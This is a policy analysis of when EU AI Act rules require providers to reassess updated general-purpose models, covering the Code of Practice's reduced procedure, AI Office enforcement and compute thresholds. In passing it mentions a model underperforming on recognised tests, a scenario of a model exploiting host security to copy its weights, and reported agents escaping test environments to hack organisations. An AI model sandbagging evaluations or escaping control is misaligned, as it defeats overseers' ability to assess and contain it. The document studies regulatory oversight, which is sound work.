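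Some parts of an assessment stay valid longer than others. Research on how attackers operate and figures for how well human experts perform on the test tasks don't depend on the model's version. A result such as "the model failed 85% of the hacking tasks" describes one version of the model with one set of tools. To reuse such a result after an update, the company should be able to explain why the update could not have changed it much.

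Age alone can also make a result inappropriate. If testers have since developed a much better method, the old result may no longer be a good guide even to the old version.

The rule makes frequent updates practical, but a company that wants to release quickly can skip needed evaluations by calling most of its old results "still appropriate". The AI Office can look for signs of this in the changelog that accompanies each updated report, which must describe how and why the report changed.

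### Three updates, step by step

#### A friendlier tone

Suppose a provider fine-tunes its chatbot model for a few hours to make its answers shorter and warmer. If the provider's framework includes a trigger point after each phase of post-training, the provider runs its lighter tests. Scores on hacking and biology stay within the usual range, and the model refuses dangerous requests as often as before.

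In that case the company has no reasonable grounds to think its justification has weakened, and it can release the update without a full assessment. It should record the results and its reasoning, because the AI Office may ask for them.

The company shouldn't assume this outcome in advance. Further fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken safety training. A warmer model might also be more effective at flattering or persuading users, and harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every assessment must cover. Sensible lighter tests for this update would therefore cover refusals and persuasion as well as general ability. If the model became markedly more manipulative, the company would still have to do a full assessment, even though the training took only a few hours.

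Even if the tests find nothing important, the update may count towards the six-month report. The model's behaviour has changed, so the company may no longer qualify for the exception for unchanged models.

#### A computer-use tool

The same provider now lets the model see a computer's screen, click, type and run programs. Suppose the provider does no new training, so the weights are unchanged and the added training compute is zero.

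Additional tools are one of the Code's examples of how a model can change materially, and Samwald and colleagues list computer use among the capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk. With computer use, a model that could previously only describe a cyberattack might carry out parts of one, or take actions that its users don't notice in time to stop. It would be hard to argue that a justification written for a text-only model covers these risks.

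The company must therefore complete a full assessment before release. It writes new scenarios for cyberattacks and loss of control, and tests the model with the tool connected. It can probably reuse its tests of what the model knows about biology if it considers whether the tool could help someone apply that knowledge, for instance by operating laboratory software.

If the company wants to launch on Tuesday 1 June 2027 and allows 20 business days for testing, it must start testing by 4 May, ignoring public holidays. If it first needs a public call of the same length to find outside evaluators, the call must open by 6 April. Most large developers would presumably keep evaluators under contract to avoid this delay.

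If a customer had built the tool instead, the provider would not have deliberately changed its model, so it could not be expected to finish an assessment before the customer's launch. The third ground would apply once the provider learned that customers were widely using the model this way, and it would then have a reasonable amount of time to reassess.

#### A long reinforcement-learning run

Suppose the provider from the earlier example, which added 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, wants to make the model better at long programming tasks.

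The Code's duties begin well before release, with lighter tests that the company runs at its trigger points during training. A trigger based only on doublings of raw compute would never fire, because the total grows by only two thirds, so there is good reason to combine compute with other triggers, such as tests at regular intervals.

If one of these tests shows that the model has reached a new risk tier, the company must deal with the problem before it finishes training, because the decision about acceptable risk covers development as well as release. The framework must already describe the safeguards that each tier requires, and the company may have to strengthen its protection of the weights against theft before it continues.

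When the training run ends, the company will almost certainly have to do a full assessment, since the training was meant to change the model's capabilities materially. Little of the old testing will still be appropriate. A model that has become better at programming is likely to be better at hacking too, and one trained to complete long tasks may behave differently when unsupervised. The company should also test its safeguards again. It can keep its research on attackers, its data on human performance for comparison, and much of its test software.

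The AI Office should already expect the update, because each Model Report must outline the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ.

### How the six-month rule emerged from drafting

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already combined continuous assessment with lighter assessment for some models, in a preamble to its rules on systemic risk. It called for particular care where a model's capabilities were uncertain or its provider lacked expertise. Under the draft, less assessment might be necessary where a new model was likely to behave like others that companies had already released safely. This allowance for similar models became the reduced procedure in the final Code, which followed three drafts.

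The second draft also contained many key performance indicators, which detailed what a company would have to produce for each measure. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed them and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. One of its 16 commitments on systemic risk was to assess risk "at appropriate points along the entire model lifecycle". The final version has ten commitments on systemic risk, and the lifecycle commitment became part of Measure 1.2.

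Little in the Code's third draft appears to have been entirely new to companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford study, found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies for most of the draft's measures on systemic risk. Such passages are weak evidence of existing practice, however, because a company can mention monitoring in a policy without committing to a full retest after a particular kind of update.

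Companies objected most clearly to fixed intervals. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticized the draft's requirement that companies report every six months on whether their safety framework was adequate and whether they were following it. It argued that the requirement was "not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers and researchers to writing redundant documents. It proposed that companies update their Model Reports only after "major shifts in a model's risk profile".

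Industry got part of what it asked for. Companies must now do the routine check of their framework every 12 months, and they must update a Model Report mainly when its justification has materially weakened. But the six-month interval still applies to reports on a company's most capable models.

The best argument for a fixed interval is that small changes can add up unnoticed. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks when the company assesses it. The company then releases monthly updates that each add three percentage points, which the team treats as too small to matter. After six updates the model completes 38%, nearly twice the original figure, though no single update looked like a major shift. The general test should catch this, because the company is supposed to compare the current model with the one it justified. But a team under pressure to release may compare each version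 only with the previous one, and a fixed date forces it to compare against the justified model as well.

The exceptions also address much of the complaint about redundant paperwork. A company whose model hasn't changed needs no six-monthly report, and one about to release a stronger model can wait until that release. The burden falls mainly on companies that keep the same model as their most capable one and adjust it often. They can reuse results but must still go through the four steps, even if every adjustment was harmless. The six-month interval is a compromise, and the Code gives no calculation to support it. A model that improves quickly could change a great deal in that time.

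### Guidance since the Code appeared

In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the Code's drafting asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and for continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology develops.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, provides some of that guidance. It examines Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company manages systemic risk. It interprets the commitment through its wording, context and purpose, and through practice in other safety-critical industries, then sets out priorities and a checklist. The study is indirectly relevant to updates, because a company's internal approvals determine when an updated report is "confirmed" and the five business days begin. It doesn't settle what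 makes a change material or how long a reasonable amount of time is.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, also from October 2026, identifies trusted access programmes as a change that companies may overlook. In these programmes, a developer gives selected users, such as biomedical researchers, access to a model on different terms from the public. Evaluations have mostly focused on the standard public version, although the special terms may materially change the biological risk. A new programme may require no model training, but it could still call for a full assessment under Measure 7.6 because it can change how people use the model and which safeguards apply.

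GovAI recommends that companies evaluate these programmes directly and link each capability threshold to a named response. The second recommendation would make a Model Report's list of conditions much more useful, because the AI Office could check both whether a condition had been met and whether the company had done what it promised. Companies could adopt some of the proposals now, but others would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

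## The reduced procedure for models judged similarly safe or safer

A company that sells one model in several sizes may have to bring in outside testers for each one. Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* reduces this work for any model that adds no material risk compared with an already accepted one. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), who founded SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on managing AI risk, explains the purpose using Anthropic's Claude models as an example. If Anthropic trained three sizes at once, showed that the largest (Opus) was safe and put similar safeguards on the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it would have very little extra to do for the smaller two.

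The company first picks a "safe reference model" and then shows that the new model is "similarly safe or safer". It makes both judgements itself, without prior approval from the AI Office. It makes them separately for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify for the reduced procedure on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

### Choosing a reference

A model can serve as the reference for a particular risk if it meets three requirements:

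- It was on the market before the Safety and Security chapter appeared, or it has been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The company has enough insight into the model's design, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards.
- The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The cut-off date is 10 July 2025, when the Code came out, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It seems to apply to each version separately, because the Code treats "model" as a single version in comparisons. A version released in December 2026 therefore can't rely on the earlier release date of a June 2025 version, even if the two are legally one model, and would need a full assessment before it could serve as a reference. Treating each version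 as a separate model also lets a company compare an update with the version it replaces.

The Code assumes that a signatory knows enough about its own models, and about another company's model if the signatory has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. A firm that modifies a downloaded model has the weights but may know little about the training data, so it would have to show that it knows enough and leave a wider safety margin for what it doesn't know.

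A model can qualify as a reference only if the AI Office already has its Model Report, which complicates Campos's example. If Anthropic delayed the largest model's report, as the Code sometimes allows, that model would apparently not yet qualify when the smaller ones went on sale.

### Comparing the new model with it

The company starts by identifying the new model's risks in the usual way. The model then qualifies on a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

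1. The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause that harm.
2. On relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight" benchmarks, all of its scores are no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

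The benchmarks are "light-weight" in size, but the company must still run them under Measure 3.2, the Code's rule for rigorous evaluations. The automated checks that companies run at trigger points can fall short of that standard, so a company can't simply reuse their scores here.

Small benchmarks also make a poor basis for claiming that two models are equal. Suppose both models solve 41% of a set of *n* tasks. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

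√(2 × 0.41 × 0.59 ÷ *n*)

If two models tie on a test of 100 tasks, their true scores could still differ by roughly 14 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 tasks, the range is about 4 points either way. It is usually narrower if both models attempt the same tasks and the company compares their results task by task. The Code tells companies to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", so a noisy test should count against a claim of similarity.

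### What the status removes and what it leaves

| Duty | When the company is exempt |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Give outside evaluators free access to support monitoring after release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Update the Model Report every six months | Only if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
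| Publish a summary of the Model Report | If the model qualifies, but the Code doesn't specify on how many risks |
| Publish a summary of the safety framework | Only if all of the company's models qualify |

Read literally, the exemption for Model Report summaries might apply to a model that qualifies on only one risk, which would defeat the purpose of publishing the summaries. The November 2025 version of METR's example framework more sensibly reduces public transparency only for the risks on which the developer has established similarity.

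Few large developers could use the exemption for framework summaries. It doesn't apply if a company's strongest model doesn't qualify as similarly safe or safer, and that model can't qualify without an equally capable reference model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of a published framework summary.

The company must still complete a full assessment, including its own evaluations, before it places a new model on the market. It must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains how both the reference model and the new model meet the criteria, and why no outside evaluator took part. It must also keep running lighter tests, monitoring the model and reporting serious incidents. If its justification for accepting the risks is materially undermined, it needs a new full assessment, even if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

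Campos's description of the extra duties as "very few" therefore sounds optimistic. The rule against duplicating work covers earlier assessments of the same model, and a smaller model with its own pre-training run has no earlier assessments. The company can at least write one report for several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others.

METR's two templates show how easy it is to read too much into the procedure. In August 2025, METR listed lighter-touch evaluations among the "streamlined" steps a developer may take, which could suggest that they replace rigorous ones. In November, it moved them to the list of steps the developer will still take. In both versions, the developer commits to full assessments only for risks on which the model does not qualify as similarly safe or safer. The Code partly supports this by referring to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the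 full assessment, but it doesn't list the company's own evaluations among the exemptions.

### If the reference loses its standing

A reference can stop being safe after other models already depend on it, for example if an incident gives the company reason to think the reference's risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months either to find another suitable reference or to do everything it skipped for the dependent model, including the outside evaluation.

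Suppose this happens on 1 March 2027. The dependent model can keep its reduced status until 1 September. But if the incident also materially undermines the case for the dependent model, the company must complete a new full assessment within a reasonable time, which may end before 1 September.

The six months apply only when the reference model no longer qualifies as a reference. If a company instead discovers that the new model was never similar to it, perhaps because users find an ability that the benchmarks missed, the Code sets no period for fixing the problem. Under METR's November template, the developer then returns the model to the full procedure and gets no extra time.

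### An example with invented scores

Suppose a company has fully assessed its main model and wants to release a cheaper variant. The invented scores below show the percentage of tasks each model completes. Each test is large enough that chance can't explain an eight-point difference.

| Risk | Test | Reference | Cheaper variant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biology | 62 | 62 | 0 |
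| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemistry | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Cyberattacks | Hacking | 41 | 49 | +8 |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Loss of control | Long unsupervised tasks | 28 | 27 | −1 |

In this example, the company has identified no other systemic risks, and the variant meets the conditions on scenarios and known differences for every risk except cyberattacks. The variant solves a fifth more hacking tasks than the reference, so it doesn't qualify on cyberattacks unless the company has evidence that the eight-point gain is minor, for instance that all the extra tasks were beginners' exercises.

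The company needs outside evaluators for the cyberattack risk, both before release and for monitoring afterwards, but not for the other three risks. It also loses the exemption from six-monthly updates, because that exemption requires the variant to be similarly safe or safer on every risk. Losing it matters only if the variant is among the company's most capable models. Any summary of the Model Report that the company publishes should cover at least the cyber risk.

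The gain in hacking could also affect the risk of loss of control. In one of METR's example scenarios for that risk, a model exploits weaknesses in its host's security to copy its own weights elsewhere. The company would have to explain why better hacking doesn't make this materially more likely. If it can't, the variant fails on loss of control too, even though its score on that test fell.

If the company owns a second fully assessed model that scores 50 on the hacking test, it could use that model as the reference for cyberattacks and the first model for biology and chemistry. Nothing in Appendix 2 prevents this, because similarity is judged for each risk. The variant would still have to meet the other two conditions against the second model.

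### How far a test score should decide

Of all EU practice, this procedure comes closest to using an evaluation result as a gate. In the example, eight points on one benchmark determine whether outsiders test the model for cyber risk. But a good result isn't enough by itself, and the company has some discretion over which benchmarks are relevant and which gains are minor. The procedure is open to objections about its references, permitted increases and benchmarks.

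#### Older models that nobody fully assessed

The cut-off date lets a company use an older model as a reference even if it has never been through the Code's full assessment. Testing was uneven at the time. Campos points out that Google released Gemini 2.5 well before publishing its system card, the document that reports safety tests, so it was unclear whether the company had run the tests before release. Some older models may also have been dangerous. Claude Opus 4 was on sale before the cut-off, and according to METR, its developer took the precautionary view that the model might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk.

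Under the Code, an older model can serve as the reference only if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The comparison must also cover safeguards. If the reference model is acceptable only because filters block dangerous requests, a new model with the same knowledge of biology but weaker filters does not qualify as similarly safe or safer.

The objection also matters less as models improve. A new model can use a reference from mid-2025 only if it is no more capable than that reference in the relevant area, which rules out today's leading models. But the exception for older models has no end date. Models still on sale must comply with the Act by August 2027, so providers will have to assess those with systemic risk. If a provider withdraws a model before then, the model may never have a full assessment, but it could still serve as a reference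 because Appendix 2 doesn't require a reference to be on sale.

#### Small increases along a chain

Suppose a company treats a two-point gain on a hacking test as minor. Its first model scores 40, and each later model scores two points higher than the one before it, which serves as its reference. The seventh model scores 52, which is 30% higher than the first, although every comparison showed only a minor gain.

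It is unclear whether the Code allows a model that went through the reduced procedure to serve as the reference for a later model. A model released after the cut-off can become a reference only once it has completed the full assessment. A model on the reduced procedure has skipped the outside evaluation, so it arguably hasn't completed the full assessment. The company could reply that the rule on outside evaluation has an exception for similar models, so a model that uses the exception has still completed the assessment.

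If chains are allowed, the Code still offers some protection against drift. The company may disregard a gain only if it causes no material increase in risk, and it must justify each comparison to the AI Office, which could follow the references back to the start of the chain. Each model must also meet the company's fixed risk criteria. If the company's next risk tier began at 50 on this test, the fifth step would reach it and the company would have to apply that tier's safeguards.

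The tiers don't detect drift that stays below the next tier. The six-monthly report, which is designed to check for gradual change, might detect it, but a model that qualifies on every risk is exempt from that report. A simple remedy, which the Code does not explicitly require, would be to compare every model with both its immediate predecessor and the last model that had a full assessment with outside evaluators.

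#### Changes that light benchmarks miss

A new model might solve as many hacking problems as its reference model but refuse fewer criminal requests or deceive its users more often, and benchmarks of ability would show no difference. METR warns that benchmark scores do not clearly map to the capacity for real-world harm, even for the tests it gives as suitable examples.

Errors in measuring ability can also favour the company. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in practice. If a company spends weeks drawing out the reference model's abilities but only an afternoon on the new model's, the new model will look weaker than it is. The same happens if the new model recognises the test and underperforms.

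The Code's text addresses both problems. The condition on known differences covers propensities and safeguards as well as capabilities, so a company can't ignore a rise in deception just because the two models' scores are similar. Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and serious efforts to bring out a model's full abilities. But the condition covers only *known* differences, and the company's own staff may be the only people looking for new ones. Outside evaluators might find more, but the reduced procedure makes their involvement optional.

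Harmful manipulation is especially difficult to test this way. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. If no relevant light benchmark exists, a model could satisfy the condition on scores because there are no scores to compare. The Code calls for companies to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, so the better reading is that a company with no adequate test has not shown similarity. On that reading, it could not claim the six-monthly exemption either, because manipulation is always among the identified risks.

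## How the AI Office checks, and what a missed re-evaluation can cost

Companies apply most of these rules to themselves. A modifier works out its own compute ratio, and a provider decides whether its own update was material. If either is wrong, the model goes on sale without an evaluation and its users probably won't notice. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to check these decisions.

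### Four powers and what they could uncover

**Requests for information** under Article 91 are the simplest way to find a missed evaluation. The Office could ask a provider for a dated list of releases, its test results at each trigger point and its reasons for treating an update as immaterial, then compare the answers with the Model Reports it already holds. It could ask a modifier for its two compute figures and how it estimated them. But the power covers providers, and a modifier that puts itself below the one-third compute threshold will say it isn't one, so the Office may need the figures to show that it was entitled to ask for them.

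Under Article 92, the Office can **evaluate** a model itself, either to judge compliance when the information it has received isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission convened a special meeting of that panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

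Suppose a company reports in its Model Report that its model completes 15% of a set of hacking tasks, and the Office measures 40% on the version now on sale. Either the model has changed or the company's testers failed to draw out its full abilities. Either would be a good reason for a new assessment.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lets the European Commission ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure for these tests, including everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the evaluators' work, so that the provider can't see which tests they ran and prepare the next version for them.

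The Commission may have difficulty finding outside evaluators. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the model's provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many experienced testers work for the large developers, and the Commission has acknowledged that the field of external evaluators is still developing.

Corrective measures under Article 93 range from added safeguards to a recall of the model. The Commission uses them after it has found a problem, so they do little to uncover one. But a provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A binding promise to retest the model after every round of post-training would be enforceable whether or not the provider had signed the Code.

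Fines under Article 101 punish breaches and give providers a reason to answer the Office's questions truthfully. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine. The same applies to giving misleading answers and to blocking an evaluation. A company that conceals a missed assessment therefore risks a penalty for the concealment as well as for the missed assessment.

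The Office can also learn of a change from other people. It has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. An employee may know that a company released an update without testing it, and a customer may notice that a model has started doing things it used to refuse.

### How much a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A modifier with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover.

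The Code is voluntary, so a fine for a missed re-evaluation would have to be based on Article 55. Breaking Measure 7.6 isn't itself an infringement, but it would be evidence that a signatory had failed in its legal duty to evaluate the model and assess its risks.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes. The Commission can reopen a closed case after "a significant change to the systemic risks" that the model poses, so a major update could lead to a reopening.

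For some companies, an interim order would be worse than a fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning the evidence points to one at first sight. The Code lets a company release an update before the AI Office has seen the new Model Report, so such an order may be the Office's fastest way to stop a version that nobody has properly assessed.

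The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Suppose a provider releases a materially changed model on 1 March 2027 and completes the overdue assessment a year later. If the breach was the release itself, the five years end in March 2032. If the breach continued until the assessment was complete, they end in March 2033. The regulation doesn't specify which reading applies to a late evaluation. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice.

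These rules for models are final. The draft the Commission published on 12 October 2026 concerns AI systems (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). It covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI features in very large online platforms and search engines. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative steps would restart the limitation period, again with a ten-year cap, and companies could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

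The draft matters for changed models because one launch can change both a model's affordances and the product around it. If a developer connects its own chatbot to a new tool, the July rules would govern a case about whether the model needed a full assessment, while the October rules, once adopted, would govern a case about the chatbot as a system.

### Signatories and other providers

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the Code. In 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign at all.

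A provider that opts out of a chapter can't use the Code to show compliance with the duties that chapter covers. xAI must therefore show in other ways that it meets the rules on documentation and copyright. Its partial signature does not affect re-evaluation, because the chapter it signed contains all the commitments on reassessing a model.

If a signatory and a non-signatory each release a computer-use tool for their models without a full assessment, the AI Office can hold the signatory to its Model Report, which had to list the conditions under which its justification would fail. The non-signatory may have written no such list, and Measure 7.6 doesn't apply to it. The Office would have to make a harder case, arguing from Article 55 itself, with support from the recital on continuous assessment, that the duty to evaluate includes a new test after a change like this.

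The European Commission makes up for this by asking non-signatories more questions about modifications, and they can also expect more requests for access to test their models throughout the lifecycle. Signing can also reduce a fine, because the Commission may treat commitments a company has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor.

A company that signs the Code thus gives the Office better evidence to use against it, but also gets a more predictable inspection. Signing is probably worthwhile for a developer that changes its models every few weeks, because it would otherwise have to defend its own interpretation of when Article 55 requires a retest.

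### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. He says the Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55. He concludes that it now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk.

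The Commission's requests concern cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, puts their number at more than 30. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests did not go to every provider because, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers.

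Virkkunen added in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models (The Next Web, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a question about model updates or the compute used for a modification.

Two of the three subjects are still relevant to re-evaluation. Answers about external evaluation could show which versions outsiders have tested. Answers about monitoring could show whether a company would notice a change in how people use its model. Such a change is one of the grounds for updating a Model Report.

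### Is an escape from testing a reason to reassess?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient. It sent formal requests asking, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

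If the model involved is on the market, such an incident is probably a ground for updating its Model Report. Measure 7.6 lists serious incidents and near misses as examples of such grounds, and the European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. These breaches include cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's control. Because the provider did not choose the change, it would have a reasonable amount of time to reassess the model.

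The provider might reply that the test version ran without the safeguards that protect the public one. The strength of that reply depends on why the Model Report judged the risk of losing control acceptable. If the reason was that the model showed no tendency to attack outside systems, an attack contradicts it, whatever safeguards were missing. If the report relied on filters and monitoring that were switched off for the test, the incident is weaker evidence against it. Other developers with similar models would have to check what their own reports relied on.

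A provider might also be able to rely on the grace period, whether or not an incident has occurred, if its model is derived from a base model that was on the EU market before August 2025.

### The research exemption

The companies can also argue more broadly that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. Huxiu bases this argument on three of the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" both depend on someone supplying the model in the EU. On this reading, an unreleased model has no provider, so nobody is bound by the duties in Article 55.

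A separate provision exempts research, testing and development before release, but not real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. An accidental escape from a contained test fits poorly with the Act's definition of real-world testing, which is a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. One could still argue that an agent that attacks a real company is operating in the real world, whatever its developer intended.

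A better reply is that the model may already have been on the market. According to The Next Web, one of the two models in OpenAI's incident was its flagship. The exemption covers activities before a model is placed on the market. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, an experimental version trained from the same base as a product on sale is legally the same model. A company that uses this rule to extend an old version's grace period to new ones can hardly treat the next version as a separate, unreleased model when something goes wrong.

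The Commission could also look at the company's risk assessment instead of the test itself. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act applied, because both incidents happened during tests. The Code gives some support to this approach, since signatories agree to assess risks during development as well as after release, but it cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not cover.

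The exemption is therefore strongest for a model that comes from a new pre-training run and has never been on sale. It offers much less protection to a company updating an existing product, and none once the company releases the update. Some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should amend the Act to cover the testing phase.

By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the Court of Justice had published a decision interpreting the one-third criterion or Measure 7.6. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, it could decide them on security or incident reporting grounds without ruling on when a change to a model is material.

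## Does compute pick out the changes that matter?

For modified versions of models with systemic risk, the one-third criterion works as a screening test, using a quick check of compute to decide which models get slower but better evaluations. It can miss a change that made a model more dangerous, or flag one that didn't. To calculate how often each happens, researchers would need compute figures and test results for many modified models, and nobody seems to have published such a collection. Individual cases can still show which kinds of change the criterion misses.

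### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the original case for compute thresholds in detail. More compute generally produces a more capable model, which can usually do more harm. Developers can estimate total training compute at little cost before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that supplies the chips, can also check the total. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a limit will normally end up with a weaker model, which discourages evasion.

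Evaluation results are easier to dispute than compute figures, because they depend on which tests the company chose and how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities. But compute figures still require trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU relies on figures that developers report themselves, and has no independent technical means of verifying them or of finding undisclosed training runs.

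Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. Evaluations would then determine which safeguards a model needs. The European Commission also calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", though it considers a compute threshold the most suitable approach at present.

Heim and Koessler were writing about the original training run, however, and they advised regulators not to count the compute used for fine-tuning and other post-training. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, describe pre-training, so they saw no empirical basis for adding later compute to the total. They also thought adding it would make little difference, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of,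 apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Yet they cited estimates that post-training can improve a model by as much as increasing its training compute 5- to 20-fold would.

The one-third criterion therefore relies on compute at the stage of development where the best-known defenders of compute as a measure thought it least informative. By their figures, hardly any of the fine-tuning that companies did before 2024 would have reached half the threshold.

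### Cheap training with large effects

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used reinforcement learning to turn V3-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained, into a reasoning model called R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked whether each final answer was correct and in the required format. The training then made the better answers more likely, without showing the model how to reason. The run had 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and went through the data 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions.

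R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also did well in programming contests and on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

The run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or roughly 101,000 GPU hours. DeepSeek then spent another 80 hours on the same number of chips, plus 5,000 GPU hours creating data, to produce the more polished R1. By comparison, the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, according to DeepSeek's report, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026).

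| Stage | GPU hours | Share of V3's training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.6% |
| Further training for R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Creating data for R1 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | 147,000 | 5.3% |

GPU hours are only a rough measure of FLOP, because chips perform more operations per hour on some tasks than on others. But the total would exceed a third only if an hour of this later work involved more than six times as many operations as an hour of V3's training. That is very unlikely, since chips usually perform fewer operations per hour when a model is generating answers than during pre-training.

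DeepSeek made both models, so under the lifecycle rule the one-third criterion would not apply to it. But it published V3's weights, and any company with enough chips could have done the same training. That company would have stayed far below the one-third threshold, even though its version would have solved more than three quarters of the competition problems, up from fewer than one in six for V3. If a company did this to a downloadable model with systemic risk, it would have no duty to evaluate the result.

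The gains also came unevenly. After about 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. A running total of compute would not have shown when the jump would come.

Other companies have produced reasoning models with little compute. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* puts the reasoning phase of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra at roughly 10^23 FLOP, and that of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning at under 10^20. Nvidia built its model from Meta's Llama, so Nvidia is a downstream modifier. If the original model took 10^25 FLOP to train, 10^23 FLOP is 1% of that. But both companies relied heavily on training data generated by other AI systems, so these figures may leave out much of the compute behind the improvement.

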